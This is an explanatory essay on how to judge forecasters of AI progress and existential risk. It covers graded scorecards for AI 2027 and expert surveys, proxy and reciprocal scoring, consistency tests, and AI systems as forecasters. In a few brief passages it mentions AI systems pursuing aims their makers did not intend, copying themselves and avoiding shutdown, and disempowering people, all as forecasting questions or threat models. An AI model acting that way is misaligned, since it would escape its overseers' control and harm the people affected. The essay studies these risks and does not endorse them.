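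A more charitable explanation is that some forecasters may expect AI to do little harm until it can carry out AI research by itself, and events to move very fast after that. They would honestly forecast an ordinary 2024 and a disastrous 2060. The tournament's finding fits both explanations equally well. Either would help to explain the zero correlation, because people whose near-term forecasts resemble everyone else's will get similar scores.

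One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask the worried forecasters what steps they expect on the way to the disaster, and when. If they have a theory, they should be able to name some, and a few have done so at length.

### Who has graded whom

The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo also wrote the 2019 review of the Good Judgment Project. In the scenario, companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. The group graded the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and raised the grade that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

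Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Futures Project and the site AI Digest to score a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of events.

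| Graded by | Period | Whose forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and partners | 2025 | 421 people, recruited mostly online | close on most tests, far too low on revenue |
| AI Futures Project, February 2026 | 2025 | its own | progress at about 65% of the forecast pace |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | to mid-2026 | their own group's | 70–90% of the forecast pace |
| State of AI Report | yearly, 2018 to 2026 | its own | 33 hits, 13 partial hits, 23 misses |
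| Todd | 18 months to October 2026 | superforecasters, experts, the public, company leaders and Todd | nearly everyone too slow |

In three of these five rows, the graders scored only their own predictions, and in a fourth they scored some of their own along with other people's. The graders had to make choices that changed the result, though nothing suggests that anyone cheated.

The AI Futures Project converted each numerical prediction in *AI 2027* into a pace, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the group didn't want that subject to dominate, so it averaged by category, which gave the 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

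METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system can complete with a given reliability. The forecast for this measure received two grades. Progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central trajectory from the forecasting group's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times when compared with the graph readers had seen, which contained an error.

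Another grade covered the scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up research at the companies that build it, which nobody can observe. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors described this measure as "more of an educated guess". The prediction's grade was low mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the speedup in April 2025.

The *State of AI Report* publishes a justification for each verdict and warns readers to be suspicious of partial hits. Its record is 48% counting only full hits and 57% with half credit for partial ones. The choice of rule matters more for the latest ten predictions, where the figures are 20% and 45%. None of these predictions has a probability attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or say what a good result would be. The report's editors point out that predicting nothing unusual would score well.

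Todd concluded that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) was harsher. Of the five settled predictions it had logged by September 2026, only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses included forecasts that AI would write 90% of code and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Ledger's hit-or-miss rule treats a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never does, whereas Todd's rule measures the delay. The Ledger also picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are unlikely to be typical of what the forecasters believe.

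### The verdict depends on the period

The survey for 2025 is the most detailed of these scorecards. Its respondents were mostly junior people working in AI. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The respondents tended to expect fast progress, and their forecasts for that one year were roughly right.

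| | When forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
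| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Accuracy depended partly on when people answered, and a few weeks affected it more than most differences in skill could. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was far too low before the announcement and slightly too high afterwards.

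Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench but only 58% of those for revenue. Respondents were better calibrated about test scores, which have a past trend that forecasters can extend, than about revenue.

Epoch AI also checked whether the people who expected the most dramatic future were better at forecasting the next year. They tended to make bolder forecasts on the tests. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on average than those who expected them later (−0.014 against 0.059, on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2, where higher is better), but chance could easily explain the difference. This matches the tournament's null result, with a larger group but only on AI and over a single year.

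*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly Forecasting Research Institute survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and the public, which is due to continue through 2028. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' answers. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Respondents to the earlier survey had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, without seeing the results from the first half of that year. On this question, those self-selected enthusiasts did better than a panel chosen for its credentials and records.

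The panel also underestimated progress on a hard set of programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. One reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

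Todd lists other forecasts that also underestimated AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

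Even the people best known for expecting fast AI progress underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published probability distributions for this speed-up. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that AI caused a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the August distributions had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

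In the February grading, progress was at two-thirds of the speed the scenario predicted, but in November it was ahead of schedule on one important measure. A scorer who stopped in February would have marked the forecasters down for predicting progress that was too fast.

### Who the best AI forecasters are

The AI Digest survey has a public leaderboard, on which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third and the forecaster Peter Wildeford 14th. Of these scorecards, it comes closest to a list of top AI forecasters drawn from a known set of entrants. But it covers one year and about ten questions, most of them correlated, so the order near the top owes a good deal to luck.

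The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually support a better list of forecasters to trust, because the same people answer many questions a month about both near and distant dates. The Forecasting Research Institute has written that it wants to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions like the programming one "to see what they believe about other topics". Some panellists did disagree with the median, including the quarter of superforecasters who expected a score of at least 60% on the programming problems by 2030. But if the organisers select them only because AI progress then sped up, the list will include everyone who expected faster progress, whatever their reasons.

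### Should early foresight count for later dates?

People who think near-term AI forecasts show whom to trust on long-term ones can point to Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years that he wrote in 2021. Nardo (2026) lists what it got right in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo predicted that programs that predict text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then act as agents. He also predicted that by 2023 they would earn enough to repay training runs costing over $100 million. A general feeling that AI would move fast would not have produced such specific claims.

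There is a real case that a few individuals scored well through skill. The case is weaker for everybody who expected fast progress, because a single period of fast progress raises all their scores. A better test is whether someone also correctly predicted what would change slowly. Public concern about AI rose less than the 2025 survey's respondents expected, and SWE-bench scores rose less than they or *AI 2027* predicted. Todd was right that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment and GDP by now, though most other forecasters were too. Someone who simply tends to predict change would miss such things, as the specialists did on green technology.

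It is harder to judge whether the visible records are a fair sample, because nobody knows how many people wrote five-year scenarios about AI in 2021 or 2011, and readers look up the one that came true. The surveys avoid this problem because their organisers know who entered. In the survey that compared the two camps' forecasts for 2025, those who expected dramatic change soon did no better than the other camp.

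The questions scored so far are not a fair sample of what matters about AI. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster graded ten predictions for 2026 that August. Each of five skills had one task with a predicted chance of about 80% that AI would manage it by December, and a harder one with a chance of about 20%. One of the 80% tasks was to solve the hardest problem at that summer's Olympiad, and several AI systems had already done so, with perfect scores. No AI system had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, one of the 20% tasks. Across the ten, progress seemed 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The forecaster still declined to raise the probabilities of the most extreme milestones to match, partly because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Almost every benchmark is biased towards such tasks.

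Skill at forecasting AI technology may also fail to transfer to subjects such as politics. Nardo argues that good AI forecasters earned their reputations by taking trend lines seriously, but that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly decide how AI goes. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, and neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* described China centralising its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete. The *State of AI Report*'s results loosely fit this pattern. With half credit for partial hits, its editors scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but 38% on geopolitics. However, they made only four geopolitical predictions, and they scored 67% on six policy predictions.

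Forecasters who share a record and a method can still disagree about later dates. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, three forecasters gave dates for an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90% sure it would happen by April 2030, while Lifland was 90% sure it would happen by October 2070. They had worked on the same scenario and were using the same model, so a reader can't use the scenario's grade to choose between them.

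Their dates have also moved a lot, starting with a shift later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then puts Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028, down from late 2029 three months earlier. By August it was November 2027. Forecasters are right to change their minds on good evidence, but a scorer must then keep every dated version, because someone with many versions will usually have one that looks prescient.

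Those are disagreements about when powerful AI will arrive. The official's question is about extinction, which would require several more things to go wrong. Suppose her 1% forecaster got that figure from AI alone, by giving a 50% chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist by 2100 and a 2% chance that such AI would then wipe everyone out. Evidence of fast progress can raise the 50% to at most 100%, making the total 2%. To reach the 25% of the most worried group in the follow-up project, the forecaster would have to raise the 2% chance that such AI would wipe everyone out, which no benchmark measures.

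The worried side argues that if powerful AI arrives in 2028 rather than 2060, people will have much less time to learn how to control it, so the 2% estimate for extinction should rise too. Nardo also credits the same forecasters with predicting, by reasoning rather than trend lines, that AI systems would pursue aims their makers didn't intend. Both points are reasonable, and the second shows a track record on something other than speed. But misbehaviour in today's systems is far from human extinction, and forecasters have no scored record on the steps in between. The official should shift her dates for powerful AI a good deal towards those of the people who foresaw fast progress, but change her extinction estimate much less on the strength of their scores alone.

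### What the questions resolving in 2030 could settle

The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. The organisers will then be able to compare the same people's accuracy at three years and at eight. If the people who did well on the first 38 questions also do well in 2030, that will be direct evidence that skill lasts over eight years. It will not show whether skill extends to 78-year forecasts.

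Several of the tournament's questions address a dispute that benchmark scores can't settle. According to Epoch AI, Lifland expects human-level AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, mainly because Erdil considers test scores a poorer guide to how close such AI is, not because they disagree about the scores themselves. The tournament asked about the share of US output from software and information services, and about how many people in rich countries are in the labour force. If scores keep rising fast but these figures barely move by 2030, Erdil's view will look better. If the figures move sharply, Lifland's will.

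Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%. If he does, an observer who began undecided between the two figures should be 90% confident in the specialists', because the outcome is nine times as likely under it. If he doesn't, the observer should be only 52% confident in the superforecasters' figure.

The batch also includes questions on global temperature, solar and wind power, epidemics and the use of nuclear weapons. These matter even to someone who cares only about AI, because they will show whether the forecasters who were right about AI can tell fast-moving subjects from slow ones. A scorer should wait until the deadline to score any of them, even those that resolve early.

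Much of the argument may be settled by the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive that year, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts will test their record harder than anything so far, but they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If companies or governments do slow it, the forecasts can't be scored as right or wrong, and the most closely watched record on AI will have a gap in its most important years.

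## Judging forecasters without outcomes

The official can't wait until 2030 to choose an adviser. Researchers have looked for signs of skill that don't depend on outcomes. Some compare a person's forecasts with other people's, some check the person's forecasts for contradictions, and some look at how the person makes forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein guessed how useful each kind of sign would be in a public tournament on existential risk. They expected ordinary accuracy scores to help little at first, because few questions would have resolved. They expected comparisons with other forecasters to help most.

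### Distance from the crowd

A *proxy score* is the squared gap between a person's probability and the group's average forecast, which is used in place of the outcome. Lower is better, as with the Brier score. Suppose three people's forecasts average 30% for a ceasefire by June and 60% for an interest-rate cut by June.

| | Ceasefire | Rate cut | Proxy score | Brier score if only the cut happens | Brier score if only the ceasefire happens |
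|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 70% | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Omar | 30% | 80% | 0.020 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Ruth | 50% | 30% | 0.065 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Ruth is furthest from the averages and has the worst proxy score. She also has the worst Brier score if rates fall and the war goes on, but by far the best if the opposite happens.

The method works when the average is close to the true chance. If an event's true chance is *q*, someone who says *p* can expect a Brier score of

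(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second part comes from the event's own unpredictability, so it is the same for everyone. If the crowd's 30% and 60% are exactly right, that part averages 0.225, and the three people's expected Brier scores are their proxy scores plus 0.225, which gives 0.250, 0.245 and 0.290. If the crowd is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no lean either way, its errors add the same amount to everyone's expected proxy score, and the ranking still holds over many questions. But if the whole crowd leans one way, everyone who shares that mistake looks skilled.

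In a test that Himmelstein ran with other colleagues, 175 people forecast each of 11 events in politics, economics and public health five times, three weeks apart. The researchers calculated proxy scores on some of the events and Brier scores on the rest, for all 462 ways of splitting the events into groups of five and six. The average correlation between the two scores was 0.44. Jens Witkowski and colleagues compared forecasters in pairs. After 30 questions, the forecaster with the better proxy score was more accurate on a separate set of questions in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The two results agree, because if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.44 also means that the forecaster with the better proxy score is more accurate in about 65% of pairs.

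In Good Judgment Project data, Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of 0.60 between proxy scores on half of a person's questions and accuracy on the other half. The correlation was 0.52 when they used only the first forecast on each question. Past accuracy was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.74, but organisers had to wait months to measure it, whereas they can calculate a first-forecast proxy score within days of asking a question. Proxy scores still helped to predict accuracy when half of each person's questions had already resolved.

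All of this evidence comes from short questions. Half of the Good Judgment questions lasted 81 days or less, and the volunteers could see their results on a leaderboard, which probably kept the crowd's average accurate. A crowd forecasting for 2100 has no similar feedback to correct its average. The 175-person study also found that proxy scores were slightly better at identifying weak forecasters than strong ones, so the official could use them more confidently to rule someone out than to pick the best.

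### Paying people to predict each other

Proxy scores can also tempt people to hide what they think. Someone who believes a risk is 25% but expects the average forecast to be 5% gets the best score by saying 5%, so the organisers never learn that person's real estimate.

In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers randomly divide forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate. They pay each team based only on how closely it predicts the other's median forecast. If both teams are able and conscientious, each team's best guess at the other's forecast is whatever the evidence supports, so each has a reason to study the question properly.

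But the teams could also do well with little effort. If every team expects the others to write 50%, then 50% wins the prize. Teams that can talk to each other could agree on any number. Karger and colleagues, in their 2022 plan for existential-risk tournaments, say that organisers need rules that make collusion and low-effort guessing impractical, so that careful work is the only worthwhile strategy.

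In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned some people to predict other forecasters' predictions and others to predict the events themselves under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. So people paid only to match other forecasters can forecast as well as people paid to be right, at least on questions that resolve soon enough to check.

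In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one. A team estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years would also predict another team's estimate, and would learn within days how accurate that prediction was. They call this a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it makes estimates less erratic, reduces systematic bias or helps to predict things that can be checked.

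### The person who is rightly alone

Any measure that rewards agreement penalizes someone who is right when everyone else is wrong. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. If people are paid for matching others, someone who knows the answer is Maine has a reason to write Florida.

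Paying people for agreement can also reward low effort. Students who grade each other's essays can agree very closely by checking only the grammar. Students who read for the argument will agree less, because it is harder to judge, so they can be paid less for better grading.

Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking each person for their own answer and for the answer that less informed people will give. Someone who writes "Maine, but most people will say Florida" shows more knowledge than someone who only writes "Florida", so the organisers can pay them more. This assumes that better-informed people know what the less informed believe, which is plausible for geography but doubtful for AI, since the tournament participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Either they were not the better-informed group, or knowing a lot about AI doesn't help much in guessing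 what others think about it.

This is a serious weakness for the official. She most needs to hear from a specialist who has noticed a danger others have missed, but that specialist would get a poor proxy score. So would the far more numerous people who hold unusual views because they are wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein accept that finding accurate forecasters with unusual views will also require other measures.

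### Contradictions

Some forecasting errors can be proven before the outcome is known. Suppose someone says that three candidates, one of whom must win, have chances of 50%, 40% and 30%. These add up to 120%. Subtracting 6.7 points from each gives the nearest set of forecasts that adds up to 100%. Whoever wins, the corrected forecasts will get a better Brier score, by about 0.004 on average across the three candidates.

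Long-range forecasts offer many chances to check for consistency. One tournament participant remembered teammates giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Conditional forecasts also have to be consistent with overall ones. If someone gives a treaty on AI a 20% chance, and puts the risk of extinction at 10% with the treaty and 30% without it, their overall figure has to be 26%. If they say 15%, at least one of their numbers is wrong.

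Atanasov and Himmelstein report that an 18-item test of this kind of consistency had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy on real forecasts, and a 9-item version 0.39. These are among the stronger results for any measure that doesn't use outcomes. Their review also covers a study that included some questions with no correct answer. People who skipped more of those questions were more accurate on the others, with a correlation of 0.46.

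A contradiction between someone's forecasts is good evidence against them as a forecaster, but consistency is much weaker evidence in their favour. For example, someone who gives extinction a 90% chance by 2030, 95% by 2050 and 99% by 2100 is consistent, even if all three probabilities are far too high.

### Habits

Forecasters' working habits are also related to their accuracy. In the Good Judgment data, people who changed their forecasts in small steps were more accurate on separate questions than people who made large jumps, with a correlation of 0.45. Frequent updating also correlated with accuracy, at 0.32. Two studies of written explanations found correlations of 0.18 and 0.32 between accuracy and frequent mentions of *comparison classes*, such as asking how many governments of a certain kind have fallen in their first year before considering a particular one. People who wrote more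 about the past were slightly more accurate, and people who wrote more about the future were less accurate.

Forecasters' descriptions of themselves are less useful. Self-rated expertise had no correlation with accuracy. Being a fox distinguished the better experts in Tetlock's early study, but calling oneself a fox barely predicted accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov and Himmelstein suspect that once a questionnaire becomes well known, people learn which answers look good.

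Updating habits matter less for a forecast about 2100, but large swings can still be a sign of poor forecasting. If someone's forecasts follow the rules of probability, the squared changes in them should add up, on average, to no more than *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting forecast. For someone who starts at 10%, that limit is 0.09 for the whole period until the question resolves. If they move between 10% and 30% once a year, each move adds 0.04, and the total exceeds the limit in the third year. Unusual news could explain this in one person, but not in a whole group. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found that most Good Judgment forecasters moved too much, and those who did tended to be less accurate.

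Comparison classes also help less with the official's question because people can choose different ones. Sceptics about AI risk tend to start from how rarely the world changes quickly, while people worried about it tend to start from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. Both groups reason from the past, as good forecasters do, but arrive at very different numbers.

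### Why good predictors of others gave lower risks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could award accuracy prizes only for questions that resolved by 2024 or 2030. For some questions, the organisers therefore also asked participants to predict their peers' forecasts and rewarded them for getting close (Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who were best at predicting their peers' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

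People who think the risks are low can read this as evidence for their view. Forecasters who are good at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be more accurate on questions that resolve soon, so they are probably better forecasters in general, and their low risk estimates deserve extra weight.

The other reading is that a group is easier to predict when it agrees with you. Suppose 60 people put a risk at 1% and 40 put it at 6%, so the group's median is 1%. If everyone assumes that others share their view, the 60 predict the median perfectly and the 40 miss by five percentage points. The 60 look much better at prediction, although nobody in this example has any skill at it. In the tournament, superforecasters outnumbered specialists and were far less likely to drop out, so forecasters who gave low estimates had this advantage.

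The pattern held for every source of risk, but these findings are closer to one result than to several, because people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Participants' accuracy on questions resolved by 2025 also gave no support to the idea that better forecasters expect less danger, though this is a weak test.

The organisers could separate the two interpretations by looking within each camp. If the specialists who predicted other people well also gave lower figures than the other specialists, being in the majority couldn't explain the difference. They could also compare how well people predicted their peers on neutral topics, such as the price of solar power, where the camps had no obvious reason to differ.

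The choice of which forecasters to trust can affect whether speeding up science looks worthwhile. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm, given that it may bring engineered pandemics sooner. The specialists' figures implied a yearly risk of extinction about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the specialists' figures and values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to speed up. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures would need to value the future far more highly to reach that conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but an official who did so only because they were good at predicting each other would be relying on a measure that may favour the larger group.

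### Nearer questions chosen to divide the camps

Researchers can look for questions that resolve soon and bear on the distant one, instead of rating people by their agreement. A useful question must be fairly likely to go either way and must change people's minds about the distant one when it resolves. An event with a one-in-a-million chance is nearly worthless as an indicator, even if it would transform someone's view.

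To find such questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (2024). They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then which events with at least a 10% chance of happening would substantially change that estimate. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think extinction was if the event happened and if it didn't.

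The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The questions were still not very informative. The researchers scored each one by how much a forecaster would learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from being told for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths that people fail to respond to effectively, scored 6.3%. The best score for a question that could resolve by 2030 was 3.6%, for one about whether AI systems will seriously disempower people in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year.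 The best popular question scored 0.3%. All of these figures come from eight people's quick guesses about very small probabilities.

The specialists and the superforecasters also seemed to want different evidence. Both groups cared about concrete harms, but the specialists put more weight on whether developers had succeeded in making AI systems pursue the intended aims.

### Eight weeks of argument

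In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

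One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

For at least half the people in each group, some question was worth at least 5–10% of what an oracle could tell them. The Institute illustrates this with one person from each side, each with a different question.

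| | Forecast now | If the answer is "yes" (20% likely) | If the answer is "no" (80% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

We can measure how useful these questions are with the log score, where lower is better. The worried participant now expects a score of 0.562 on the catastrophe question, and 0.533 after learning the answer to the nearer one. An oracle would bring the score to zero, so the nearer question provides about 5% of the improvement an oracle would. For the sceptic, the expected score falls from 0.056 to 0.051, or about 9% of that improvement.

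If the answer to both questions is "yes", the two people end up close together, at 6.2% and 3.4%. But "no" is much more likely for each question, and two "no" answers would leave them at 29.7% and 0.4%, further apart than when they started. Waiting for the best available evidence would therefore most likely make each person slightly surer of what they already thought.

The participants' other answers help to explain why so little will be settled by 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. They also gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. They disagreed mostly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.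 Forecasts of AI's economic effects over the next few years may help to settle when human-level AI will arrive, but they were not strong evidence about catastrophe for either side.

A nearer event can change people's minds without showing whose forecasts are better, because two people who give it the same chance get the same score whatever happens. Even if one side does better on the 2030 questions, the Institute leaves open how far the official should trust that side's forecasts for 2100.

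### Milestones six to 24 months away

In their 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues propose regular tournaments on AI milestones between six and 24 months away. Organisers would track the accuracy of AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately, then give the more accurate groups more weight on longer-term questions.

In a small contest from 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how AI systems would score on standard tests. AI specialists and superforecasters both expected much less progress than there was, and superforecasters from the company Hypermind were furthest off. In the second year the AI specialists were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still guessed too low. Comparing the two rounds showed that the AI specialists had adjusted faster, which a single set of scores could not have shown.

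Milestones go out of date quickly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the best AI score rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, and the leading systems have since scored too close together for the test to separate them. Organisers would have to keep writing new questions, so a forecaster's scores in different years would be based on different tests.

The last step is to turn short-range scores into weights for long-range forecasts. Sarma and colleagues call this an open problem, since forecasters who are well calibrated on short-range questions may not be on long-range ones. They also accept that if AGI comes within a few years, most of their proposals will come too late to be useful. A tournament that began today would not have its first 24-month results until the end of 2028.

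### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters are in some ways easier to judge than people. A system can answer thousands of questions without getting tired or dropping out, so luck averages out sooner. A scorer can also ask it the same question in ten different ways and look for contradictions.

AI systems already forecast better than most people. On ForecastBench, the typical member of the public ranked second in 2024 and 22nd by October 2025. Superforecasters were still ahead then, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best AI model. On Metaculus, a team of top human forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in four quarterly contests in a row from 2024 to 2025, and in May 2026 the humans still led every individual system. If improvement continues in a straight line, AI systems will match the best humans between late 2026 and mid-2027. Nearly all the questions in these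 comparisons resolve within months.

An AI system's record is hard to use because developers replace their models within months. Each new model is a different forecaster, so no system builds up a ten-year record. If developers keep an old model in service, its forecasts get worse as its knowledge goes out of date.

Scorers can partly avoid the wait by testing a system on questions that have already resolved. A model that has seen nothing written after 2021 can forecast 2025, and the scorer can mark the answers at once. Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Telling a model to pretend that it doesn't know what happened works badly. In one set of tests, its scores differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know. Letting a model search the web for old articles can also reveal what happened later, because pages often carry the wrong date or have been edited since.

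About 1.65% of the AIA Forecaster's search results contained information from after the forecast date, according to its developers. On old questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers also ran a live test, where leaks were impossible, but said its 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from a betting market's. Tests on old questions seem to be worth something, since several systems that did well on them have also done well on live questions, though so have some systems whose developers never ran such tests.

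A test with an AI model also gives reason for caution about proxy scores. Metaculus staff adjusted the model's instructions until its forecasts were closer to the site's crowd forecast than before. But on about 350 live questions, the model earned 2.8 points per question with the new instructions and 4.7 with the old ones. There are several possible explanations, including that the crowd forecasts the staff used were out of date. Another, which would also apply to human forecasters, is that a forecaster who is already about as good as the crowd has little to learn from copying it.

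In principle, someone could test AI on much older questions by training a model only on text written before 1997 and giving it the questions about nuclear weapons and borders that Tetlock's participants answered that year. Such a model would have far less to learn from than today's systems, so its score would be weak evidence of their accuracy. The test also would not add to the evidence about history, since even a thousand AI forecasters would be forecasting the same few countries.
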